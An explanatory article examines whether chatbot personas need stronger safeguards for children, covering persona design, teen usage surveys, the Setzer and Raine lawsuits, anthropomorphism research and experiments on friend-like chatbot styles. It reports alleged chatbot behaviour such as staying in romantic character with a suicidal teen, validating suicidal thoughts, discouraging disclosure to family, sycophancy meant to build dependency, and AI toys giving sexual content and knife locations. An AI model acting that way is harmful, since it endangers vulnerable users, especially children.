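# Do chatbot personas need stronger safeguards when the users are children?

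## Chatbot personas and the children who use them

A chatbot persona is the consistent character, manner and role that a chatbot presents to its user. It can be as simple as ChatGPT's polite, helpful tone, or as elaborate as a character with a name, a face, a life story and a declared love for the user. Since 2024, parents in the United States have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, and legislators and companies have argued over whether people under 18 need extra protections from these personas.

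People on both sides of that argument tend to treat two questions as one: whether a persona makes a chatbot riskier for anybody, and whether it adds more risk for a child than for an adult. If a doting character does as much harm to a user of 40 as to a user of 14, that is a reason to build better chatbots for everyone, but special rules for minors need some further argument.

### How a persona is made

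A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. A chatbot uses it to write a reply one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the conversation so far and the pieces already added. The training text includes the voices of doctors, novelists, bullies and lovesick teenagers, and the model can continue in any of them. Somebody has to choose one, because the prediction procedure doesn't determine who is speaking.

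The easiest way to give a chatbot a persona is with written instructions, which developers call a system prompt. The company places them before the user's first message, usually where the user cannot see them, and the model follows them as it continues the conversation. The instructions do not change the model itself, so the same model can play a different character when given different instructions. Developers can also train the model further. They show it many sample dialogues in the manner they want, or have people rate its replies, and then adjust the model's internal numbers to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. A manner that comes from training persists even without instructions. Most products combine the two methods. Even a chatbot without a name or a backstory has a persona, because its makers trained it to sound a certain way.

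Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in September 2022, let users create characters by writing a description from the character's point of view, a greeting and sample conversations. Users rated each character's replies from one to four stars, and the ratings mainly affected that character. Many of the characters came from existing fiction or were versions of celebrities.

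An invented example shows how much a few lines of instruction can change a chatbot's reply. Suppose a 14-year-old girl types, "nobody sat with me at lunch today, i think they all hate me." A model instructed to be a helpful assistant might reply: "That sounds like a lonely lunch. One bad day doesn't tell you what everyone thinks, though. Is there someone in your class you could sit with tomorrow, or a teacher you'd feel all right talking to?" Suppose the same model is instead instructed: "You are Robin, sixteen, the user's best friend. You are warm and funny and you never break character." It might reply: "Ugh, their loss!! I've been thinking about you all day. You've always got me, and I would never leave you sitting alone. Tell me everything."

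Robin has not had a day or thought about anyone. In the second reply, Robin claims to have feelings and promises loyalty, which is known as a relational style. Robin also accepts the girl's account of her classmates without question and directs her back to the chatbot, whereas the first reply directed her to other people. These features can occur separately. A developer could write an equally warm Robin who nags the girl to go and find her friends. The plain reply, "that sounds like a lonely lunch," is sympathetic too. When somebody claims that "personas" are dangerous, it is worth asking which of these features they mean.

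### Companion chatbots and general assistants

A companion chatbot is one that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, comes to its users as a tool for many tasks. (Statutes draw the line in places of their own.)

Companion chatbots do much more than adopt a friendly tone. In *AI Companions*, a presentation of research by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, Robb describes Nomi, an app whose users can create several companions, write a backstory for each and put them in a group chat. Robb thinks Nomi's long-term memory creates an illusion that the relationship is deepening. The app's terms require users to be at least 18, but Robb saw no effective enforcement. Robb also lists the characters that Meta built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, where a child could come across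 one without looking for a companion app.

The division between companion apps and general assistants is rough. Much of what people did on Character.AI, such as playing text adventures or practising writing fiction, was not companionship in the ordinary sense. A general assistant can also become a companion without the company changing a setting. A user may ask it to act as a friend, and that request then works like a system prompt. Perhaps more often, the change is gradual. The model's replies build on the conversation so far, so a run of confidences and affectionate messages makes an affectionate reply more likely. Persistent memory, which uses earlier conversations to shape later ones, can carry that tone from one day to the next. Every general assistant also has the three features that, according to Scientific American, lead teenagers to take their troubles to a chatbot instead of a person: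 it is always available, its conversation seems empathetic, and it projects confidence.

### How many children use them

How a chatbot is used doesn't always match the type of product it is, so the results of surveys on "AI companions" can vary widely depending on what the researchers counted. The figures below are all for the United States.

The most careful survey of what adolescents do with chatbots comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,458 adolescents aged 13 to 17, conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025 with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Of these adolescents, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. The survey asked about purposes rather than about "companions" as a category. Ordinary purposes were the most common,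 with 57% having used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun or entertainment. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%), though the latter group amounts to nearly one in five chatbot users. Some parents seem unaware that their teenager uses chatbots, since only about half said that their teenager did.

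A December 2025 Pew report found that 59% of adolescents had used ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Gemini, 20% for Meta AI, 14% for Microsoft's Copilot, 9% for Character.AI and 3% for Claude, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Character.AI was the only listed product built around characters. Its figure is now out of date because the company closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025.

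The press and legislators cite a much larger number. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used AI companions at least once and 52% used them regularly, meaning a few times a month or more. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters that are available for a chat at any time, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions. It included general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude when respondents used them as companions, and respondents decided for themselves whether they had. The 72% could therefore include teenagers who had talked to a chatbot character only once, for a few minutes.

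In the same survey, one third of respondents used companions for social purposes, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from the California School Boards Association. That is less than half of the 72% headline figure, though still well above Pew's 12% and 16%. The remaining gap may come from the wording, since Pew never used the word "companion" and offered entertainment as a separate answer. A reasonable estimate is that between an eighth and a third of American adolescents had used a chatbot for something like companionship by 2025. The 72% is better read as the share who had ever tried talking to a chatbot as if to a character.

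The newest survey also includes younger children. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 used AI, nearly a quarter of them every day, and that more than four in ten had never had a parent or guardian talk to them about AI safety. The survey ran online from 18 to 26 March 2026. The polling firm SSRS invited the children through parents on its panel (*The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). The 86% covers AI of any kind and doesn't measure use for companionship. Recruiting through parents, as Pew's survey also did, may make children less willing to report private conversations.

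In February 2026, one in ten American adults reported using chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among those aged 18 to 29, it was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Young adults reported more of this use than adolescents had a few months earlier, but the size of the difference means little because the two questions were not worded identically and habits were changing quickly. Still, these surveys give no sign that turning to a chatbot for comfort is mainly a childhood habit. If children need stronger safeguards, the reason must be how this use affects them.

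### The Garcia and Raine cases

Two deaths have shaped the public debate more than any survey.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. In the preceding months he had talked at length with a Character.AI chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024 (Garcia v. Character Technologies). She alleged that her son had become intensely emotionally attached to the character and had withdrawn from the people around him. Her lawsuit also alleged that the company had released an untested product without adequate safeguards and with features meant to keep users engaged. According to the lawsuit, in his last conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot stayed in character and asked him in romantic terms to come home.

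The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as it protects films and video games, and that product liability law does not apply to services or intangible ideas (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). In May 2025 the federal judge let the suit go ahead, saying she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision did not establish what caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its chief executive, agreed to settle this suit and several related ones on undisclosed terms. No court has found that the character contributed to Setzer's death, and after the settlement none is likely to. Character.AI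 filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and significant trouble earning revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it within a few months. They allege that the chatbot validated those thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from telling his family. Courthouse News reports that, according to their complaint, ChatGPT came to affirm whatever he expressed "in a way that felt deeply personal." The claims include wrongful death, negligence, product liability and failure to warn.

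OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that his use broke OpenAI's terms of service. The chat logs are in evidence, but the two sides interpret them differently, and no court has yet decided between them.

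Raine v. OpenAI is now part of a much larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, be coordinated so that they could share evidence-gathering and argue common legal points together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. On 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

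The Setzer and Raine cases are often mentioned together, but the persona plays a different part in each. Setzer was talking to a character with a name, a fictional past and a romantic role. Because that character can be separated from the underlying model, one can ask whether a plain assistant would have answered him differently. The Raine case has no such separate character. His parents object to ChatGPT's human-like language, expressions of empathy and readiness to agree, which are part of its ordinary manner. That manner is also a persona, but OpenAI produced it for all its users, and no one had to choose it. Rules written in response to Setzer's case might restrict romantic role-play without changing ChatGPT, while rules written in response to Raine's would apply to every general assistant on the market.

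Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints allege the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. The complaints cite as evidence the imitation of human emotion and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests).

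The lawsuits provide very little evidence on whether children are at greater risk than adults. Each describes a single case, and there is no way to know what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently or if there had been no chatbot. OpenAI presses this weakness when it points to Adam Raine's earlier difficulties. Nor do all the claims involve children. Swift describes claims in the San Francisco proceeding on behalf of adults as well as children, and one of the first 13 suits arose from a murder-suicide by a grown man. Adults were affected too, but a list of lawsuits can't establish their relative risk because it leaves out how many people of each age had similar conversations and came to no harm.

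## How children of different ages understand a chatbot with a personality

A persona may do more harm to a child than to an adult, partly because the child may not understand what they are talking to. A 5-year-old who believes that a toy loves her is in a different position from an adult who enjoys pretending that it does. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. Adults do this with cars and printers, so showing that children do it with chatbots is little evidence that personas harm children more. It is harder to find out whether children do it more than adults, or are less able to step back from it.

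### Why people see a person in a machine

Much of the research starts from a 2007 theory by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo of three factors that make a person more likely to anthropomorphize.

The first is ready knowledge of humans, which they called elicited agent knowledge. Everyone knows a great deal about people, beginning with themselves, and uses that knowledge when something unfamiliar resembles a person. A robot can resemble a person in its body, voice or gestures, or by seeming to belong to the user's own group, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. A chatbot persona creates a similar resemblance through a name, a life story and the word "I". A character who claims to be 16 and writes like a 16-year-old adds the sense of a shared group when the user is a teenager.

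The second factor is effectance motivation, the wish to predict what something will do. If a thing behaves erratically, assuming it wants something is a quick way to guess its next move. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in five studies and found that people anthropomorphized more when an agent's unpredictability gave them a stronger need to make sense of it. Chatbots invite the same response because they word their replies differently each time and users can't see how they work.

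The third is the wish for company, or sociality motivation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) notes in a summary of earlier research that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphize. A persona appeals to this wish when it introduces itself as a friend, is available at any hour and takes the user's side. But the loneliness comes from the user, so the same character can seem more like a person to a lonely child than to her less lonely sister.

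The theory applies at every age. It gives some reason to expect small children to anthropomorphize more, because they have learned a lot about people and almost nothing about software, but it doesn't predict how much more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses "anthropomorphism" only for the user's interpretation and has a separate term for the human-like features that a designer adds. This distinction is useful because a company or a legislature can change those features but has less control over how a child interprets them.

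### A review of 35 studies

In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) review much of the research on children and current chatbots. They searched three databases for studies in English, published between 2022 and August 2025, that reported original data on people under 18 using a chatbot that ran on a large language model or similar generative AI. They read 178 papers in full and rejected 143, of which 118 had the wrong users or the wrong kind of interaction, 22 involved older kinds of chatbot and 3 were not empirical. Of the remaining 35 studies, 28 used OpenAI's models. Most of the chatbots were educational, and few resembled the romantic characters on Character.AI. Most children used them for one session or a few.

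Jayathilake and Ma sorted the features that led children to anthropomorphize into four groups, which they call drivers. A human-like persona appeared in 19 studies. In one of them, Canadian pupils aged 11 to 13 who were learning to design things for other people consulted Noel, a chatbot playing a 12-year-old with low vision. Supportive companionship, as when a chatbot introduced itself as "your AI friend", appeared in 16 studies, and adaptive scaffolding (help that adjusts to the child) appeared in 14.

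The paper matches these three drivers to the three factors of the 2007 theory: persona to knowledge of humans, companionship to the wish for company, and scaffolding to the wish to predict. The last match is weak because the paper argues that good help reduces a child's uncertainty about the chatbot, whereas Waytz and colleagues found more anthropomorphism when uncertainty was greater.

The remaining driver, in ten studies, was a character that wasn't human, such as a tree, an emu or a lagoon. Children treated these as social beings too. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent conversation is enough by itself to produce this response, so giving a chatbot a less human appearance may achieve little. This is a useful warning against regulating avatars but not dialogue. But the evidence that conversation is enough by itself is weaker than they suggest, because several of these characters had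 other human features, such as the talking tree's cartoon face.

The review also describes five outcomes. In the most common, found in 20 studies, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, seeing it as a teacher, a teammate, a friend or occasionally a parent. In 12 studies they explained breakdowns in human terms, saying, for example, that a silent chatbot was tired, hungry, scared or dead. Another 12 showed contradictory reactions. Some children thanked the chatbot, some felt stupid beside it, and in one case teenagers set out to torment it. In ten studies, children explored social limits by telling the chatbot secrets or asking about its life. Eight studies contained what the review calls dual consciousness.

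Two of the studies illustrate these categories. In a South Korean museum, 36 children aged 6 to 12 used chatbots to learn about minerals. They asked about rocks, but they also asked questions they might ask a new acquaintance, such as what the chatbot liked. Another South Korean team built a chatbot called ChaCha to help children aged 8 to 12 talk about events in their lives and how they had felt. Children confided in it as they would in a close friend, and some were frustrated when it repeated itself or forgot what they had told it. Jayathilake and Ma give the children's ages for nearly all the studies they cover, but they give the number of participants only for the museum study.

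### Dual consciousness

Dual consciousness means knowing that a chatbot is a machine while treating it as a social being. A child may correctly explain that people programmed the chatbot and then ask it what its favourite colour is. Jayathilake and Ma compare this to suspending disbelief while watching a play, and do not regard it as confusion. They call it the most protective of the five outcomes because a child who remembers that the chatbot is a machine can stay critical of it.

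They also say that it is largely missing in the youngest children. Their explanation draws on Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who divided childhood into stages of reasoning. He thought that children in the preoperational stage, up to about 7, readily attribute awareness and intention to things that respond or move by themselves. In the concrete operational stage, from about 7 to 11, they reason logically about tangible things, and in the formal operational stage, from about 12, they can reason about abstractions. The idea that a program can produce friendly sentences without feeling friendly is fairly abstract, so on this view the children most inclined to think a chatbot is alive would also have the most trouble correcting that belief.

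The studies in the review support this less firmly than the theory does. Older children recognised a chatbot's standard disclaimers, such as "As an AI language model", and could say what they meant. But the two studies that found this had participants aged 7 to 13 and 9 to 14, so neither tested preschoolers. In two studies, children described a chatbot as made by humans but able to think for itself, and one of these involved a reading partner for children aged 4 to 7. So at least some young children hold both ideas in a simple form.

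It is also unclear how much protection the double view gives. Freire and colleagues argue that users of any age may respond to a computer as if it had a mind, even when they know it is a computer. They compare this to still seeing a face in a cloud after remembering that it is a cloud. If they are right, adult users normally hold the double view too, and a notice repeating that the chatbot is a machine would tell many of them something they already know.

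### Preschool and primary-age children

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), researchers asked children whether a storytelling chatbot could do things such as see, know, feel and imagine. The children credited it with abilities of all these kinds but rated their parents higher overall. The researchers also used light sensors on the head to measure blood oxygen in a part of the brain that is active when people think about other minds. In one region, activity was related to how strongly a child believed the chatbot could perceive things, although the relation depended on the experimental condition. The researchers suggest, as one possible reading, that such children may have been working harder to follow the chatbot's point of view.

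*Anthropomorphizing Technology* (Festerling and Siraj, 2021) warns against treating children's anthropomorphism as a simple mistake. Infants and young children often pretend that a toy is a person, and they clearly understand that they are pretending. According to the paper, voice assistants such as Alexa are a more complicated case. Children rarely see adults hold a serious conversation with a doll, but they may often see their parents talk to a voice assistant and act on its answers. They could reasonably conclude that the assistant, unlike the doll, really is someone to talk to.

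Toys that run on language models look like something to pretend with, but they also answer. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the company Curio, and interviewed each child and a parent afterwards (University of Cambridge, *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*). UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation* reports that the children were 3 to 5 years old and that the toy contained an OpenAI chatbot. The findings came out in March 2026 (CHIA, *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards*, 2026).

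Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it that they loved it. One suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautioned that this might be only vivid imagination, which can't be ruled out with 14 children and no ordinary teddy bear for comparison. The toy's replies are easier to judge. When a 5-year-old told the toy "I love you," it answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a 3-year-old said they were sad, the toy misheard, told the child not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next. When another 3-year-old held out an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

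With a cloth rabbit, the child would have played the rabbit's part and had it accept the present, but Gabbo generated its own reply, which didn't fit the game. The researchers' worry about sadness is more serious, because a child who turns to the toy instead of an adult when sad may get no comfort from either. MyJoyOnline's *AI toys for young children need tighter rules, researchers warn* reports that Curio told the BBC it builds its toys around parental permission, transparency and control, and that research into how children interact with AI toys was a priority for the year.

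The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 holiday safety report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. One, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places in a house to look for knives. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the products the group had flagged. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain without evidence of safety testing, and that the government was investigating a plush bunny sold for toddlers that had given sexualised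 replies.

Adults ran the PIRG tests, so the results show what the toys can say but not how often a child would hear it. The results also provide little evidence about personas. A persona makes the panda's list of knives more dangerous only if a child is more willing to believe or obey a panda than a plain box with no name, and the tests did not measure that.

By primary school, children understand more about chatbots and also tell them more. In the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children this age compared chatbots with Google and calculators, and contrasted the chatbot's "internet mind" with a person's "creative brain". Yet the children who confided in ChaCha, who were 8 to 12, still talked to it as a friend.

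### Adolescents

Much of the concern about teenagers and chatbots is about how teenagers respond to social feedback. Ignorance of what a chatbot is does little to explain their attachment to one. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) draws on brain research and consultations with specialists to argue that ages 13 to 18 are a distinct and sensitive period. The brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature before those that control impulses and plan ahead. Adolescents can reason well when little is at stake, but appear more prone to risk when they feel strong emotions or other people are reacting to them. They are also turning from parents to peers, and they learn from the disagreements and embarrassments this involves. A chatbot that always approves of them would not give them these experiences to learn from.

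This argument is plausible, but most of the evidence behind it concerns peers and laboratory tasks. That evidence does not show whether a chatbot's approval affects a 15-year-old the way a classmate's does, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that research on the effects of chatbots has lagged behind their adoption.

She also cites a British survey of 1,000 young people by the online safety organisation Internet Matters. It found that 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like "talking to a friend". The figure was 50% among children classed as vulnerable because of special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. A wish for company could explain the difference, though the survey cannot show that it does. A child can also feel this way without believing that there is a person inside the chatbot.

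Jayathilake and Ma include one study of the kind of chatbot that prompted the lawsuits. Its researchers analysed posts on the discussion site Reddit and interviewed families about the use of generative AI by 13- to 17-year-olds. Some teenagers knowingly used the persona for comfort, treating characters as romantic partners who offered stability. Others did so for amusement, deliberately provoking or abusing characters to see how they would react.

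### Do the stages hold up?

Jayathilake and Ma conclude that a child's stage of development determines how the child anthropomorphises a chatbot, and that designing one chatbot for all ages is therefore risky for the youngest. Several of their claims link a behaviour to a particular stage, and how well each claim is supported depends on the ages of the children in the underlying studies.

| Behaviour | Stage given in the review | Studies behind it | Ages studied |
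|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a chatbot as a romantic partner | Formal operational only | 1 | 13–17 |
| Deliberately abusing a chatbot | Formal operational only | 1 (the same study) | 13–17 |
| Abandoning a chatbot after repeated failures | Concrete operational only | 2 | 6–11, 7–13 |
| Seeing it as human-made yet autonomous | Preoperational and concrete operational | 2 | 4–7, 7–12 |
| Recognising its disclaimers | Concrete and formal operational | 2 | 7–13, 9–14 |

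The claim that romantic attachment "requires" adolescent reasoning comes from a single study that included only adolescents. The younger children in the review were mostly reading stories, writing code or asking about science. They had little opportunity to fall in love with a character, so we can infer almost nothing about their stage of development from the fact that they did not.

The boundaries between stages are also a problem. Jayathilake and Ma meant to list each study under every stage its participants spanned, but they list one of children aged 2 to 8 only under the preoperational stage, and one of participants aged 10 to 19 only under the formal operational stage. An 11-year-old counts as concrete operational in an Italian study of 10- to 12-year-olds but as formal operational in the Canadian study with Noel. Jayathilake and Ma say that the stages are approximations and that many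 studies did not report detailed ages.

Another problem is that the paper's results section cites three studies, including ChaCha, as evidence that children disclose intimate matters, but its discussion cites the same three as evidence of "emotional dependency" from the concrete operational stage onward. ChaCha's designers built it to get children talking about their feelings, so a child who does this is using it as intended and isn't necessarily dependent on it.

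Research from outside the review suggests that children's understanding does change with age, but not neatly by stage. *Between living and nonliving* found that 3-year-olds attributed more psychological properties to humanoid robots than 4- and 5-year-olds did, although all three ages fall within Piaget's preoperational stage. The two older groups did not differ significantly. Children also attributed more of these properties to robots that responded to them, as every chatbot does. But *Development and Correlates of Anthropomorphism* found no change with age among 74 children between about 4 and 6, whether the researcher interviewed them or had them describe short films. A sharp drop around the fourth birthday, followed by little change for two years, would fit both results, though the two studies measured different things.

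### Children and adults compared

To show that children are more susceptible than adults, researchers need to give both groups the same task. Jayathilake and Ma's review of 35 studies cannot provide that comparison because it excluded research focused on adults. The study in which children rated a chatbot below their parents cannot provide it either, because only the children gave ratings.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites four studies as evidence that children and younger adults tend to anthropomorphize more than older adults. This suggests a difference with age, but the dividing line isn't at 18, because younger adults are grouped with children. The studies were published between 2020 and 2022, too early to have tested ChatGPT or later chatbots. A fluent chatbot might narrow the gap by leading older adults to anthropomorphize more, or widen it by increasing the tendency further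 in children.

Festerling and Siraj agree with the psychologist Gabriella Airenti that children's anthropomorphism differs from adults' in complexity, not in kind. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. A limited understanding of machines is a reasonable ground for extra caution with a child of 3 or 4, even though the studies are small. It is a much weaker ground with a 16-year-old, who probably believes much the same about a chatbot as a 20-year-old does. If 16-year-olds need more protection, the reason is more likely to be that a friendly manner affects them strongly even when they know it comes from a machine.

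## How a friend-like manner affects trust, closeness and reliance

Researchers can test how strongly a friendly manner affects young people by changing the way a chatbot talks while keeping its advice the same. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports an online experiment that came close to this, with 284 pairs of American parents and children. The children were 11 to 15 years old, with an average age of 13, and nine in ten had used ChatGPT. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they filed their plan publicly in advance, which left them less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

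### Two versions of the same conversation

Each participant read two conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, a group has ignored the student's ideas for a school project, and the chatbot encourages the student to tell the group how that felt. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to write the conversations, and asked it to write the chatbot as a best friend in one and as a caring assistant without real emotions in the other. The conversations were 175 and 179 words long.

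The first chatbot uses a relational style. It says it hates what happened to the student and is proud of them for thinking of trying again, and it promises, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The second uses a transparent style, which is supportive but makes clear that the speaker is a machine. It mentions once that AI doesn't experience feelings, never uses the word "I", and talks about what many students feel and what research shows about teamwork.

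Neither chatbot has a name or a life story. Even the relational one directs the student back to the classmates, so its friend-like manner is mild compared with that of many characters on companion apps.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on 1-to-5 scales between opposites, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly". Five scales measured how human the chatbot seemed and five measured how likeable it was. Trust, emotional closeness and helpfulness had only one scale each.

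| Children's average rating (1 to 5) | Relational style | Transparent style | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

The clearest effect was on closeness, and the effect on trust is less certain. Kim and colleagues controlled for the children's experience with chatbots and any mental health diagnoses, and they list human-likeness, likeability and closeness as findings that held, but not trust. If the effect on trust is real, it matters because the two chatbots gave much the same advice, so the children would have trusted one more because of how it talked.

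Children probably found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful than the relational one, although Kim and colleagues conclude that they found the two similarly helpful. If that conclusion were right, a company could drop the relational style without making its chatbot less useful. But the gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31 points), and it missed significance only in an analysis that adjusted for the children's characteristics. Going by the published averages and the spread of the ratings, an unadjusted comparison would have found a clear difference. The transparent chatbot still scored well, at nearly 4 out of 5.

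### Who preferred the friend

Participants then said which chatbot they would choose. Among the children who picked one or rated both equally good, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Among parents, the figures were 53.4% and 28.8%. The children's percentages leave out 31 children, most of whom did not want to chat with either. Including them lowers the relational chatbot's share to about 60%. When asked for a reason, some children said they liked the transparent chatbot's honesty.

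The children who chose the relational chatbot tended to have weaker family relationships. Based on their parents' answers, those relationships scored 46.6, compared with 51.9 for children who chose the transparent chatbot, on a scale where 50 is average and about two thirds of children score between 40 and 60. The first group also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress. The two groups did not differ clearly in their relationships with other children or in social isolation, and depression was not significantly linked to preference.

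On this basis, Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to "socially and emotionally vulnerable" adolescents. That is a strong phrase for a group whose anxiety was almost exactly average. Only the children who chose the transparent chatbot, about 35 of them, stood out, because they were less anxious than most. The link with family relationships has somewhat better support, because the relational group also scored lower on that measure than the children who liked both chatbots equally.

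### How far the experiment can be taken

The children read one short scene in which a chatbot comforted somebody else, and did not chat with it themselves. If they had talked to the relational chatbot about their own bad day, they might have felt much closer to it, or they might have grown tired of its eager manner after ten minutes.

The student's lines also differ between the two conversations. With the relational chatbot, the student calls the day awful, admits to feeling unimportant, and thanks the chatbot. With the transparent one, the student says only that the day "wasn't good" and doesn't thank it. Some of the difference in closeness may therefore come from watching a student open up and feel better.

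The experiment also cannot show which part of the relational style had the effect. The relational chatbot claims to have feelings, praises the student, promises to be there and chats like a teenager, while the transparent one does none of this and adds a disclaimer. A legislator who wanted to ban only the promise of constant availability could not tell from these results how much closeness would remain. Kim and colleagues suggest testing such features separately.

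The parents are an imperfect adult comparison group because it is unclear whom they were choosing for. According to the paper's description of the procedure, participants chose a chatbot for their own lives, but the question printed in the supplement asks parents to choose one for their child. A mother may well want an honest helper for her 12-year-old and still prefer the friendlier chatbot for herself. The printed answers also describe the chatbots to parents as the friendly "best-friend" and the honest "helper", labels that the children did not see. Parents rated both chatbots too, but the paper analyses only the children's ratings, so it cannot show whether adults felt less close to the relational one than children did.

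### Adults respond to it too

The evidence on adults is stronger, because researchers have had them talk to a chatbot for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that made it act more like someone seeking a relationship. It joked more, claimed emotions more often and showed more interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People in the smaller trial had a single conversation.

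On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging than the cold ones, but no more helpful. Their ratings were also 10 points higher for feeling understood and 6 points higher for sadness when conversations ended. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and people found the warmest ones less appealing. After four weeks, the conversations had not discernibly improved participants' psychological or social health.

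The effect on reliance was small, at under 3 points. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they used its advice or information, which is much milder than being unable to cope without it. The topic of conversation made more difference. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters scored nearly 9 points higher than those assigned to discuss British politics. Making a chatbot less friend-like may therefore limit reliance less than critics hope if children keep talking to it about their troubles.

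A warm manner is no longer limited to companion apps. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was warmer than the one they had used as their starting point.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt closer to a warmer chatbot and, to a lesser extent, to a more competent one. Some users would therefore still grow fond of a chatbot because it was good at helping them, even if the company deleted every "I care" from its replies.

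The children in Kim's study and the adults in Kirk's both felt closer to the friendlier chatbot. The studies used different scales and tasks, so they can't show which group responded more strongly.

### From closeness to reliance

Emotional reliance on a chatbot is a greater concern than feeling close to it, which does no harm in itself. Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or self-worth so much that it displaces other support. For example, a girl may be relying on a chatbot in this sense if she tells it about a bad day and no longer tells her sister, but not if she tells them both.

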